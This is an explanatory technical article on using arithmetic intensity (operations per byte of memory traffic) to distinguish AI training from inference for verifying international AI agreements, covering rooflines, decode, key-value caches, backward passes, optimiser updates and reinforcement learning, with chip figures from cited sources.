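# Arithmetic intensity as a way to tell AI training from inference

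## What is arithmetic intensity, and why would an inspector measure it?

Arithmetic intensity is the number of calculations a chip performs for each byte of data it moves to or from its main memory. Engineers use this ratio to work out whether arithmetic speed or memory speed limits how fast a program runs. It may also matter to AI governance, because the two main jobs of an AI chip, training a model and running a finished one, often have very different ratios. An inspector who could measure the ratio might learn which job a data centre is doing without reading its code.

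Some proposed agreements would limit AI training but not inference (the running of finished models), so inspectors would need to tell the two apart. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, ask how rival governments could check that known chips are not taking part in a large training run. They focus on the size of training runs because it roughly indicates danger and existing rules already use it, though they concede that it will become a weaker indicator as algorithms improve. Switching off every chip would rule out such a run, but it would also stop services that people depend on. The party that runs the chips (the operator) therefore has to show the outside party that checks them (the verifier) that any work still running is permitted. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible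 AI Development*, add that such checks are useful even among parties who mean to comply, because an organisation that suspects its rivals of cheating may race ahead for fear of falling behind.

The most direct way to check what an operator's chips did is to repeat the work. The operator keeps a register of the work, and a data centre that both sides trust re-runs a sample to see whether the results match. This requires the operator's code and often the model itself. Scher and Thiergart think some governments may come to guard these as closely as the location of their nuclear weapons, so they would like a method that needs only high-level facts about the chips, such as power draw, how busy the cores are, or how much data flows within and between servers.

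Sorting jobs into types using this kind of evidence is called workload classification. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) use the term for a cloud provider's attempt to categorize a customer's job, and they divide AI jobs into design, training, enhancement (such as fine-tuning) and deployment. The evidence can be as coarse as a billing record of how many chips a customer rented and for how long, or as fine as the share of memory bandwidth that a single chip is using. In interviews for the paper, commercial providers said they often already collect data at this finer level to improve their services. Under the proposed scheme, the customer declares what the job is and the provider checks the declaration against the data.

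Scher and Thiergart are less hopeful because they consider a harder opponent, a state with money to spend on deception. They write that many of these signs look easy to fake, for instance by accepting training that runs 20% slower so that it resembles inference. They propose giving an inspector brief access to the code to confirm that the chips are doing inference and to record their power draw as a baseline for later comparison. Researchers have tested classifiers on workloads that nobody was trying to disguise, but a more basic question is why memory traffic would differ between training and inference.

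### Training, inference and the terms that go with them

An AI chip consists mainly of a core that specialises in multiplying matrices and a stack of fast memory beside it. *How to Think About TPUs*, a chapter of Google DeepMind's online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, describes Google's chips this way. A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, most of which form matrices. The model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector of d numbers. Running the model means multiplying these vectors by one weight matrix after another. For Llama 3-70B, a Meta model with 70 billion weights, d is 8,192.

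Training sets a model's weights. The chips run a batch of text through the model, work backwards to find how each weight contributed to the errors, and then change the weights in a final step called the optimiser update. They repeat this many times with new text. Inference uses the model to answer a request, and the weights stay fixed.

Inference has two phases. In prefill, the chip processes the whole prompt in parallel. In decode, it produces the answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on the tokens before it. To avoid repeating work, the chip stores some results of the attention calculation (the part of the model that relates each token to earlier ones) in a key-value cache and reads that cache at every decode step. The cache grows with the length of the text. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) gives a cache size of 42.9 gigabytes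 for a single request with 128,000 tokens of context on Llama 3-70B, whose weights take up 140 gigabytes.

A batch is the set of sequences that the chip processes together. In training these are passages of text, and in decode they are usually requests from different users, each of whom receives one new token per step.

### The roofline

Suppose a job needs F calculations and has to move Q bytes between the chip and its main memory. The chip can perform at most P calculations per second and move at most B bytes per second. The arithmetic then takes at least F/P seconds and the transfers at least Q/B. Chips can usually calculate and transfer at the same time, so the job takes at least as long as the slower of the two. Dividing F by that time gives the highest speed the job can reach:

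attainable speed = min(P, I × B), where I = F/Q

Arithmetic intensity, I, is measured in floating-point operations per byte (FLOP per byte). In the roofline model, named for the shape of its graph, attainable speed rises in a straight line with intensity until it reaches the chip's peak, P, and then stays flat. The corner is at I = P/B, where B is the memory bandwidth, and this value is called the chip's machine balance. A job with a lower intensity is memory-bound, meaning its arithmetic units are idle part of the time while they wait for data. A job with a higher intensity is compute-bound, and faster memory would not speed it up.

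The roofline is an upper limit, and real jobs fall short of it. If a chip could not overlap calculation and transfer at all, the job would take the sum of the two times, which is never more than twice the longer one (*All About Rooflines*, How To Scale Your Model). The same chapter reports that NVIDIA's H100 usually reaches only 80 to 85% of its advertised peak. Memory bandwidth can fall much further short. *RPU* (Adiletta, Wei and Brooks, 2026) profiled the H100 during distributed decode and found it using 32% of its peak memory bandwidth, partly because starting each small operation takes time. A chip that calculates slowly may therefore be running a low-intensity job, or it may be running any sort of job inefficiently. Speed alone cannot distinguish the two, so an inspector needs to measure both the calculations and the bytes moved.

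The ratio must also count the right bytes, which for training and inference are those moved to and from main memory. Engineers calculate the same ratio for traffic between chips, but it follows a different rule. How To Scale Your Model works through a multiplication split across two of Google's chips, in which the network stops being the bottleneck once the matrix is more than 8,755 numbers wide, regardless of the number of tokens.

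### The intensity of one multiplication

Suppose we multiply a d × d weight matrix by N token vectors at once. N, the number of tokens per pass, is the number of token positions that share one read of the weights.

The result contains dN numbers. Each is a sum of d products, which takes d multiplications and d − 1 additions, or roughly 2d operations. The total is about 2d²N operations.

Now the traffic. The chip reads d² weights and dN input numbers, and it writes dN output numbers. If each number occupies b bytes, the chip moves b(d² + 2dN) bytes. Dividing the operations by the bytes and cancelling d² gives:

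intensity = (2N/b) / (1 + 2N/d)

The numerator gives the operations per byte if only the weights had to be moved. Loading a weight from memory moves b bytes, and the weight is then used for one multiplication and one addition for each of N tokens. The denominator corrects for the token vectors, which must also be moved. When N is much smaller than d, the correction is small and intensity rises roughly in proportion to N. As N becomes very large, the vectors account for nearly all of the traffic and intensity levels off at d/b.

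With 8-bit numbers (b = 1) and d = 8,192, processing one token per pass gives an intensity of 2 FLOP per byte. The intensity rises to 482 with 256 tokens and 4,096 with 4,096 tokens, and it cannot exceed 8,192.

The formula assumes that the vectors go out to main memory and back, which is often not true on real chips. Every AI chip has some faster memory on the chip itself. If the vectors stay there, the 2dN term disappears and intensity is 2N/b, so 256 tokens would give 512 FLOP per byte where the full formula gives 482. Tiling can lower the ratio. A large matrix does not fit in on-chip memory, so the software cuts the multiplication into tiles and loads some of the data several times. How To Scale Your Model gives an expression for this case that comes to 512 FLOP per byte for 16-bit numbers and tiles with sides of 1,024, however large the full matrices are. Two operators who run the same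 model on the same chip can therefore show somewhat different ratios if their software tiles the work differently.

The formula also leaves out the key-value cache. Each request has its own cache, so adding requests to a batch adds bytes as fast as it adds calculations. How To Scale Your Model has a similar exercise, where each vector in the batch is multiplied by its own matrix and the intensity is about 2 FLOP per byte for 8-bit numbers at any batch size. Patel and Singh describe attention during decode as memory-bound however many requests the chip serves together. Decode in large batches will therefore have a lower intensity than the formula gives for the weights alone.

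The resulting ratio depends only on the number of tokens per pass (N), the width of the model and the size of each number. It doesn't depend on whether the weights change. If N is 256, the tokens could be one user's prompt, the next token for each of 256 users, or a snippet of training text in a forward pass. The multiplication by the weights is the same in each case, and so is its ratio. How To Scale Your Model likewise notes that the batch size in these calculations counts tokens, whether they come from one sequence or many.

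Training means changing a model's weights. A verifier who measures arithmetic intensity learns roughly how many tokens share each read of the weights, and has to infer whether the weights are changing. Inferring training from high intensity is sound only if training needs many tokens per pass and honest inference can run with few. Either condition could fail, because both depend on how people choose to run these systems.

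### Where the line falls on real chips

NVIDIA's H200 SXM is a useful running example. Its datasheet (NVIDIA 2023) and product page list a peak of 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second (TFLOP/s) and a memory bandwidth of 4.8 terabytes per second. The datasheet footnotes the first figure "With sparsity", meaning that the chip skips calculations on weights that are zero in a regular pattern. NVIDIA says this doubles the performance of the matrix cores, but it doesn't help with ordinary dense matrices. For those, the peak is about 1,979 TFLOP/s, so the machine balance is 1,979 divided by 4.8, or about 412 FLOP per byte. A verifier who used the advertised figure would draw the line at 825, twice as high as it should be.

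The H100, the H200's predecessor, has the same 8-bit peak but slower memory, at 3.35 terabytes per second according to NVIDIA. For the newer B200, the analysis firm SemiAnalysis gives 2,250 TFLOP/s at 16 bits, or 4,500 at 8 bits if the rate doubles as it does on the H100 and H200. The online notes *Memory-Bound Inference* put its memory bandwidth at 8 terabytes per second. For Google's much smaller TPU v5e, *How To Scale Your Model* uses 394 TFLOP/s and 0.81 terabytes per second.

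The last column of the table, calculated with the intensity formula, gives the number of tokens per pass at which multiplying by 8-bit weights becomes compute-bound for a model as wide as Llama 3-70B.

| Chip | Dense 8-bit peak (TFLOP/s) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Machine balance (FLOP per byte) | Tokens per pass at the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 SXM | 1,979 | 3.35 | 591 | 318 |
| H200 SXM | 1,979 | 4.8 | 412 | 217 |
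| B200 | 4,500 | 8.0 | 563 | 302 |
| TPU v5e | 394 | 0.81 | 486 | 259 |

The multiplication with 256 tokens per pass, which has an intensity of 482, is compute-bound on the H200, since 482 is more than 412. On the H100 it is memory-bound, and the roofline caps it at 482 × 3.35, about 1,614 TFLOP/s, or 82% of the peak. The two chips can do arithmetic at the same rate, so the difference comes entirely from the memory. The B200 would run the multiplication about 2.4 times as fast as the H100, but it would still be memory-bound there. Whether a job is compute-bound depends on both the job and the chip, so a verifier who set a threshold on one model of chip and applied it to another would misread some jobs.

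Going from 8-bit to 16-bit numbers halves both the intensity and the chip's peak rate. The machine balance falls with the peak rate, so the H200's line stays at about 217 tokens. But operators often store weights in 8 bits and calculate in 16, which nearly halves the memory traffic without changing the amount of arithmetic. How To Scale Your Model calculates that this lowers the line on the TPU v5e from 240 tokens to 120, neglecting the traffic in token vectors. The same change lowers the H200's line to about 109. A verifier who does not know the format could be wrong about the number of tokens per pass by a factor of two.

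The line set by machine balance has moved up over the past decade, but not since 2022. Lecture notes from the University of Washington state the usual view that each generation of chips adds arithmetic faster than memory bandwidth, which would raise machine balance steadily. *Memory-Bound Inference* reports a rise from 29 FLOP per byte for NVIDIA's P100 in 2016 to 591 for the H100 in 2022, and estimates that balance doubles with every generation. Its later figures are too high for this comparison because they use peak rates that assume sparsity, while the older ones do not. With dense 16-bit rates throughout, balance rises from 29 for the P100 to 156 for the A100 of 2020 and 295 for the H100, but is lower for the H200 (206) and the B200 (281).

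Some chip designers are deliberately lowering this threshold. Cerebras and Groq build chips that use on-chip memory as their main memory, as Adiletta and colleagues note, so weights need not come from outside the chip. An inspector can then learn very little about the job from the ratio of calculations to off-chip bytes. How To Scale Your Model similarly warns that the 240-token rule for TPUs no longer holds when the weights sit in the much faster on-chip memory.

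Adiletta and colleagues propose a chip for decode with far more memory bandwidth per unit of arithmetic. They report that decoding 32 requests at a time on the H100 runs far below the compute ceiling. In simulations of their own chip, the same batch size leaves the attention layers memory-bound but makes the ordinary weight multiplications compute-bound. Both chips are running the same inference workload.

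## Why does generating one token at a time leave the arithmetic units idle?

Suppose one person is chatting with a model on a single chip that nobody else is using. To produce the next token, the chip multiplies a single vector by each of the model's weight matrices in turn, so N, the number of tokens per pass, is 1. The chip reads each weight from main memory, uses it for one multiplication and one addition, and then discards it to make room for others. It has to read all the weights again for the following token.

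The chip can't process several tokens with one read of the weights, because the model can't start on a token until it has chosen the one before. The weights also don't fit in the chip's own memory. *Hardware-Efficient Attention for Fast Decoding* (Zadouri, Strauss and Dao, 2025) describes the H100 as having 132 processor blocks with 256 kilobytes of on-chip memory each. That comes to about 34 megabytes, while the weights of a large model take up tens of gigabytes.

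### A 70-billion-parameter model on an H200

A dense model uses all its weights for every token. If it has 70 billion weights stored in one byte each, they fit in the H200's 141 gigabytes of memory. The chip reads memory at 4.8 terabytes per second, so reading the weights once takes 14.6 milliseconds, and it can produce at most about 69 tokens per second.

The arithmetic takes far less time than reading the weights. Each weight needs one multiplication and one addition, for a total of 140 billion operations, which the H200 could finish in 0.07 milliseconds at its dense 8-bit peak. Even if the chip overlaps reading and calculating perfectly, its arithmetic units have work for only about 0.5% of each step. Dividing the job's intensity of 2 FLOP per byte by the chip's machine balance of 412 gives the same fraction.

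Changing the number format does little to reduce this idleness. With 16-bit weights, the H200's limit falls to 34 tokens per second. The intensity halves to 1 FLOP per byte, but the peak rate also halves, so the chip still uses about 0.5% of its peak. Singh (2026), in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*, does the same calculation for the H100 and concludes that no software improvement could raise the use of the arithmetic units above a fraction of one percent. With 4-bit weights, the H200 could reach 137 tokens per second, at 4 FLOP per byte.

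Adding chips also raises the speed without changing the ratio. Eight H200s that each hold an eighth of the weights can together read all the weights eight times as fast as one chip, which would allow about 550 tokens per second if communication between the chips took no time. Each chip would still do 2 operations for every byte it reads. The ratio is also the same for larger and smaller models, so an inspector who sees a ratio near 2 learns something about how the operator is using the model but almost nothing about its size.

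### The key-value cache

The chip also has to read the key-value cache, which holds a key vector and a value vector for every earlier token and so grows as the conversation gets longer. Attention runs in several parallel units called heads. To process a new token, a head forms a query vector and multiplies it with each stored key to score each earlier token. It then adds up the stored values, weighted by their scores.

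Suppose the conversation has s tokens so far and each head's vectors contain h numbers. Computing the scores takes s products of two vectors, or about 2sh operations. The weighted sum takes another 2sh. The head has read sh numbers for the keys and sh for the values, so:

operations per cached number = 4sh / 2sh = 2

If each number occupies b bytes, the intensity is 2/b FLOP per byte, ignoring the comparatively small step that turns scores into attention weights. In ordinary multi-head attention, every query head has its own keys and values, so reading the cache has the same intensity as reading the model's weights. A long conversation slows such a model down, but its intensity stays at 2 FLOP per byte with 8-bit numbers.

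Many current models use grouped-query attention instead, where several query heads share one set of keys and values. If g heads share each set, the chip can read a cached number once and use it g times, which gives 2g operations per cached number, or 2g/b operations per byte. This assumes the number stays in on-chip memory until all g heads have used it, as *NVFP4-MLA* (2026) states for its own version of the calculation. For 16-bit numbers, Zadouri and colleagues also get an intensity of about 1 for multi-head attention and about g for grouped-query attention.

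Llama 3-70B has 64 query heads and 8 sets of keys and values in each layer, so g is 8 and the cache reads have an intensity of 16 FLOP per byte at 8 bits. *Multi-Head Low-Rank Attention* (2026) reports the same numbers of heads for Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. Latent attention, a newer design, has about 15 times the intensity of a grouped-query model in the comparison in *NVFP4-MLA*.

Adding the two streams together shows how much this matters for a single request. For each token of the conversation, Llama 3-70B caches a key and a value, each 128 numbers long, for 8 sets in each of 80 layers, or 163,840 numbers in total. The table uses Singh's formulas for total operations and bytes, with 8-bit weights and an 8-bit cache on one H200.

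| Tokens in the conversation | Cache read per new token (GB) | Speed limit (tokens per second) | Intensity (FLOP per byte) | Share of 8-bit peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 0 | 69 | 2.0 | 0.5% |
| 8,000 | 1.3 | 67 | 2.3 | 0.5% |
| 32,000 | 5.2 | 64 | 3.0 | 0.7% |
| 128,000 | 21.0 | 53 | 5.2 | 1.3% |

A longer conversation slows the model but raises its intensity, because each byte of the cache supports 16 operations and each byte of the weights only 2. However long the conversation gets, this model's intensity cannot pass 16, and the H200's machine balance is about 26 times that limit.

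The weights also remain the larger stream until the context is very long. For a single request to Llama 3-70B, Singh calculates that the cache overtakes them only at about 427,000 tokens, more than the model accepts. Some newer models do reach that point. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (Ho, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Qwen-3.5-397B-A17B, which has 397 billion weights but uses only 17 billion of them for any one token. With a million tokens of context, it has to load 15 gigabytes of 8-bit cache per new token, about as much as the weights it uses.

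### What profiling has found

These are calculations, and a real chip might behave differently. *SARATHI* (Agrawal, Panwar and colleagues, 2023) provided an early check by profiling LLaMA-13B, a 13-billion-weight model, on an NVIDIA A6000 with sequences of 1,024 tokens. All the main operations had high intensity in prefill, even with a single request, but their intensity was more than two orders of magnitude lower in decode.

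With one request at a time, a decoded token took about 200 times as long as a prefilled one. With 18 requests, the most the chip's memory could hold at that length, it still took 16.7 times as long. Running just one of the model's 40 layers freed enough memory to test much larger batches, and decode saturated the chip at around 256 requests, far more than would fit with the whole model. Larger batches greatly reduced the time per token for weight multiplications, but not for attention.

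The A6000 and LLaMA-13B are both old, so a more recent measurement is a useful comparison. *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode* (Ma, Afzal and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of several models of about 4 billion weights on an H200 at 16 bits, where the machine balance is 206 FLOPs per byte. NVIDIA's profiler counted the operations and memory bytes for each piece of work. For a single request, the multiplications in prefill ran at the chip's compute ceiling, while those in decode did about 1 FLOP of useful work per byte, as the formula predicts.

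The profiler, however, measured about 8 FLOP per byte. The H200 processes these multiplications in tiles eight columns wide, so when there is only one token vector it pads the rest of the tile, and the profiler counts the padded operations too. By this count, decode is still far below the machine balance, but by a factor of about 26 rather than about 200. A verifier who set a threshold from the formula and then measured with hardware counters could therefore be off by a factor of eight at the low end. A chip serving one request would presumably also look much the same by this count as a chip serving eight.

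Ma and colleagues also tested whether arithmetic speed was the limit by lowering the clock of the H200's processor cores from 1,980 to 780 megahertz while leaving the memory at full speed. A compute-bound job would have lost about 60% of its speed. Nearly all the models lost around 1% or less of their speed when generating about 1,000 tokens per request, whether the chip was serving one request or 32.

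Part of this idle time comes from software on the host computer, which launches each operation on the chip separately. At the normal clock speed, the H200 was running an operation less than half the time and spent the rest waiting for the next launch. So the experiment is good evidence that the arithmetic units are idle, but it doesn't prove that memory bandwidth is the only reason.

Chen (2026), in *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, examined this second cause more closely by timing three models of 7 to 8 billion weights on four NVIDIA chips, with one request at a time. Chen compared each result with the time needed to read the weights and cache at the chip's advertised bandwidth. For Qwen-2.5-7B with 2,048 tokens of context, the L4, a small chip with slow memory, ran at 81% of the speed its advertised bandwidth allows. The H100, which has about 11 times the bandwidth, ran at 27% of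 its own limit.

Chen then recorded the whole sequence of operations and had the chip replay it, which removes most of the launch delay. The H100 ran 1.26 times as fast as before, and the L4 only 1.03 times as fast. Replay saved about 3 of the H100's 14.8 milliseconds per token, well short of the gap, so other overheads must account for the rest.

The 69 tokens per second in the 70-billion-weight example is therefore an upper limit, and real software may run much slower. Launch delays should matter less there than in Chen's tests, because each layer of the larger model holds about three times as many weights, so each operation takes longer. The delays also don't change arithmetic intensity, because a chip that waits between operations still does the same number of calculations for each byte.

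### Where this picture applies

The intensity is 2 FLOP per byte when a chip handles one request and produces one token per pass. If the chip processes requests from several users together, one read of the weights serves all of them, so the intensity rises with the number of requests. Speculative decoding, which guesses several tokens with little compute and checks them in one pass, can raise it even for a single user.

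Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token, are a partial exception. For a single request, the chip still does 2 operations for each one-byte weight it reads, but it reads far fewer weights. Qwen-3.5-397B-A17B needs about 17 gigabytes of weights per token at 8 bits, while a dense model of the same size would need 397. The speed limit therefore has to be calculated from the active weights.

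The gap between 2 and 412 is specific to data-centre chips, which have a great deal of arithmetic capacity for their bandwidth. *RooflineBench* (Bi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared five consumer and edge devices, including a Raspberry Pi 5 and an Apple M1 Pro, and found machine balances between about 9 and 38 FLOP per byte. Decode is usually still memory-bound on such devices, but its arithmetic intensity is much closer to the machine balance. Runs with long prompts and short answers came closest, which fits the pattern in the table above. However, among models scaled to 1.5 billion weights, those with grouped-query attention were the least efficient, behind those with multi-head attention, so sharing cached values does not guarantee a higher ratio in practice.

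Small devices also run models for one user at a time. Chen lists robots, autonomous vehicles and assistants on local hardware, which need the next token for a single person or camera feed and have no other requests to batch with it.

Data centres have strong reasons to avoid serving one request at a time. In Ma and colleagues' tests, processing 32 requests at once instead of one cut the energy per token by a factor of more than 20 when the models generated about 1,000 tokens. NVIDIA's speed comparison for Llama 2 70B uses 8 requests at a time on the H100 and 32 on the H200, and Singh treats 32 to 256 as normal for services that aim for high throughput. An operator who gave each user a separate H200 would leave more than 98% of its arithmetic capacity unused, even in a long conversation. Some may do so for customers who will pay for speed, but an inspector should expect most honest inference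 in a data centre to show a higher ratio than the textbook case of a single request.

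## Why is a training step compute-bound, and which parts of training are not?

During decode, a model must generate each token before it can process the next. In training the text already exists, so the chip can process every position of a passage at once, and thousands of tokens share each read of the weights. For example, Reflection AI used sequences of 16,384 tokens to pretrain Beam, a mixture-of-experts model with 501 billion weights (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

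If a chip multiplies a weight matrix by 8,192 tokens at a time, with d = 8,192 and one byte per number, the intensity formula gives 16,384 / 3, or about 5,500 FLOP per byte. That is 13 times the H200's machine balance of 412. The margin is the same with 16-bit numbers, which training mostly uses. Tiling narrows it to about two and a half times, since How To Scale Your Model gives 512 FLOP per byte for 16-bit tiles and the H200's machine balance at that precision is 206.

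Mixture-of-experts models exceed the compute-bound threshold by a smaller margin because each token uses only a few of the experts. Beam uses 23.4 billion weights per token, or about one in 21 of its weights. If one sequence of 16,384 tokens were spread evenly over the experts, each expert would get somewhat fewer than 770 tokens, which is still more than three times the roughly 217 needed for the H200 to be compute-bound. Reflection AI also divides the experts among many chips and sends each token to the chips that hold its experts, so an expert can receive tokens from several sequences at once.

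### The forward and backward passes

In the forward pass, the model predicts the next token at every position in the passage. The training program compares these predictions with the real text and computes the loss, a single number that measures how wrong they were. The matrix multiplications are the same as in inference. The main difference is that the chip keeps each layer's inputs, because it will need them again shortly.

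The backward pass runs from the last layer to the first and works out how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. Call the layer's weights W, its inputs X (a d × N matrix, one column per token) and its outputs Y = WX. The chip arrives at the layer with another d × N matrix, E, which records how the loss would change with each number in Y. It then has to compute two products:

weight gradient: G = E Xᵀ

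input gradient: Wᵀ E

G has one number for every weight, and the optimiser uses G to update W. The input gradient becomes the E of the layer below.

For G, the chip multiplies a d × N matrix by an N × d matrix, which takes about 2d²N operations. It reads 2dN numbers and writes d². For the input gradient, it multiplies a d × d matrix by a d × N matrix, reads d² + dN numbers and writes dN. Each product takes as many operations and moves as much data as the forward multiplication, so all three have the same intensity. The backward pass therefore takes twice as many operations as the forward pass, which is why *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for AI infrastructure, counts 2 operations per weight per token for inference and 6 for training, excluding attention.

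The ratio therefore can't tell a verifier whether a chip is running the backward products, which inference does without.

Operators who run short of memory can discard the saved inputs and recompute them during the backward pass. Reflection AI did this for its longest sequences, though not in pretraining. The recomputation repeats forward multiplications, so it is compute-bound too.

A few small operations in these passes, such as normalising each vector or applying a function to every number separately, are memory-bound because they do only a handful of calculations for each number they load. Reflection AI merged many of them into larger operations, so the chip doesn't have to write intermediate results to memory and read them back.

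### How busy the chips are in practice

Even when training is compute-bound, the arithmetic units don't run near their peak. Engineers measure this with model FLOPs utilisation (MFU), the rate at which the chip does the calculations the model strictly needs, divided by the chip's advertised peak rate.

Reflection AI pretrained Beam on 6,144 NVIDIA GB300 chips at an MFU of 21% in steady operation, or 18% including the slow periods after restarts. In midtraining, a later stage on more specialised and longer texts, the median MFU was 13.7% with sequences of 32,000 tokens and 7.7% with 512,000. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtering dangerous material out of training data, reports a much higher MFU of 56% on a smaller run with 128 H100s.

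Part of the shortfall arises because a chip may not be able to reach its advertised peak. The H100's is 989 TFLOP/s at 16 bits, but *Deep Ignorance* cites 794.5 as the most that anyone can get from a matrix multiplication. Using that as the peak would raise the paper's MFU from 56% to 70%. *LLMQ* (2025) multiplied two very large matrices on NVIDIA's L40S and got about 270 of the advertised 362 TFLOP/s. The same test gave slightly more than the supposed peak on two consumer cards, so an MFU is only as accurate as the peak used to calculate it.

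Waiting accounts for more of the loss in large runs. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) estimates that sharing weights and gradients has an overhead of 10 to 15% at 64 chips, and that splitting the layers into four successive groups of chips leaves them idle 15 to 25% of the time. It recommends an MFU above 40%, and Beam was well below that. Reflection AI doesn't break down the loss, but it describes some of the causes. One normalisation routine occupied so much of the chip that network operations couldn't run alongside it, and replacing it cut the time per step by 10%. The run also recovered from failures 103 times, and typically took 34 minutes after each recovery to get back to 90% of its normal utilisation.

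Some of the decline at long sequence lengths may come from how operations are counted. Reflection AI leaves attention out of its operation count because attention was only about 2% of the total in pretraining. Long texts need more attention arithmetic per token, so the 7.7% probably understates how busy the chips were.

Low utilisation, like low speed, doesn't show that a job is memory-bound, and some inference has higher utilisation than some training. *An Efficient vLLM-Based Inference Pipeline for Unified Audio Understanding and Generation* (2026) measured models generating audio on one H100. MFU was 0.1% to 0.3% with one request at a time but reached 9.95% with many requests together, which is higher than in Beam's midtraining on long texts.

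The "GPU utilization" figure in ordinary monitoring tools is not a substitute for MFU. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) points out that this figure can stay high in memory-bound work while MFU falls.

### The optimiser update

Once the chip has the gradients, it updates the weights, which takes very little arithmetic. The most common method is Adam or its close relative AdamW. For every weight, Adam keeps two running averages, one of the gradient and one of the gradient squared. It updates both averages, corrects them for having started at zero, divides the first by the square root of the second, and moves the weight by a small multiple of the result.

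Kukreja, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *FORGE*, put this at roughly a dozen operations per weight. If every number takes 4 bytes, the chip has to move:

- 16 bytes in, for the weight, the gradient and the two averages
- 12 bytes out, for the new weight and the two new averages

That is 28 bytes for about 12 operations, or 0.43 FLOP per byte, which is lower than decode for a single user. Each weight has its own gradient and its own averages, so batching cannot spread the memory traffic over more operations. Sixteen-bit numbers would halve the bytes, but the intensity would still be below 1.

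To update one billion weights, a chip has to move 28 gigabytes, which takes 5.8 milliseconds at the H200's full 4.8 terabytes per second. Kukreja and colleagues could get at most 4,252 gigabytes per second from an H200's memory, and a standard version of AdamW that handles many weights in one operation reached 61% of that. At that rate the update would take about 11 milliseconds. A plainer version reached only 24%, so the update would take about 27 milliseconds.

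The update takes the same time regardless of how much text the step processes, so its share of the step time falls as the batch grows. The table gives ideal times per billion weights on an H200, with 16-bit numbers in the forward and backward passes, 32-bit numbers in the update and d = 8,192. The last column is the total number of operations in the step divided by the total bytes moved.

| Tokens per step | Forward and backward passes (ms) | Adam update (ms) | Average intensity (FLOP per byte) |
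|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 3.1 | 5.8 | 89 |
| 2,048 | 12.4 | 5.8 | 332 |
| 8,192 | 49.7 | 5.8 | 1,069 |
| 16,384 | 99.4 | 5.8 | 1,695 |

With 8,192 tokens, the update takes about a tenth of the step, and the average is still five times the machine balance of 206. With 512 tokens, the update takes longer than everything else and the average falls below the line. The crossover is at about 1,200 tokens per step. Large pretraining runs are far above it, but someone fine-tuning a model on short examples, a few at a time, could easily be below it without trying to hide anything. (Whether an operator could run a large training job this way on purpose is a separate matter.)

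Kukreja and colleagues measured a case like the top row, training Llama 3.1-8B on an H200 with 512 tokens per step. With the faster standard version of AdamW, training ran at 185 TFLOP/s, under a fifth of the 16-bit peak. Their own software does the update in the same operation that computes each piece of the gradient, so the chip never writes the gradient to memory. This cut the step from 134 to 110 milliseconds. The gain shrank as the batch grew, because the update was a smaller part of the step.

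This matters to an inspector because the update is one of the few things that training does and inference doesn't. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) found in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* that the update makes training particularly recognisable in a chip's power draw. But on a single chip, the software in *FORGE* mixes the update in with the compute-bound work of the backward pass, so there is no separate update phase. The update still moves 12 bytes per weight at 16-bit precision.

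Some optimisers aren't purely memory-bound. Muon, a newer method, processes a whole matrix of running averages at once by multiplying matrices. The intensity formula with N = d gives the intensity of multiplying two d × d matrices, so this part of the update can have an intensity in the thousands. An operator who switches optimisers for ordinary reasons might therefore remove most of the low-intensity phase.

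### Exchanging gradients

In a large run, many groups of chips hold copies of the same weights and train on different text. After the backward pass, each group has gradients from its own text only. The groups have to add these gradients together before updating the weights, or their copies would stop matching.

The network is much slower than the memory. Each of Reflection AI's chips has 400 gigabits (50 gigabytes) per second of network bandwidth between racks, about a hundredth of the H200's memory bandwidth. A chip with one billion weights has 2 gigabytes of 16-bit gradients, so sending them across that network once takes at least 40 milliseconds. The forward and backward passes over 8,192 tokens take 50 milliseconds on an H200 at peak speed.

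If a chip does nothing else during the gradient exchange, it calculates little and reads little from memory. It still has to add the gradients it receives to its own. Each addition reads two numbers and writes one, which is a sixth of an operation per byte at 16 bits. So few bytes are involved that an inspector who averages over a whole step would hardly notice, but one who takes readings every few milliseconds would see the chip alternate between very high intensity and near idleness.

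This alternation is easy to see in a cluster's power draw. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (2025), by engineers at Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA, describes each step as a computation-heavy phase followed by a communication-heavy one. *EasyRider* (2026) reports that because all the chips run in sync, a large cluster's power draw may drop by 80 to 95% within a fraction of a second, and that this happens every few seconds.

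Operators have an incentive to remove these pauses because idle chips cost money. Reflection AI, for example, sends gradients in fixed-size pieces while the backward pass is still running, and collects updated weights from other chips during the forward pass. The length of any remaining pause depends on how well communication overlaps with computation, so an inspector can't count on seeing one.

### Reinforcement learning

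In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes much of its own training text. Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026) describe the process as a loop in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*. The current model generates several answers, called rollouts, to each task. A checker scores them, and the training program changes the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The updated model then generates the next set.

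Generating the text is ordinary decode, and *SortedRL* (2026) identifies memory bandwidth as the main limit on its speed, as in most systems that serve language models. The updates that follow run forward and backward passes over the finished text, so they are compute-bound like the rest of training.

Generation usually takes most of the time. Gholipour and colleagues cite earlier measurements of roughly 70%, 85% and over 90% of each step, all from systems in which the update waits for the answers to finish. Their own tests gave 49% with fairly short answers and 58% with longer ones. Other measurements fall in the same range:

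- *EfficientRollout* (2026) found 58 to 71% over the first 20 steps with Qwen2.5-7B.
- *Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts via System-Integrated Speculative Decoding* (2026) found 65 to 72% in two settings.
- *History Rhymes* (2025) found 84% for a coding model and 91% for a mathematics model when answers could run to 16,000 tokens, and over 95% at 32,000 or more.

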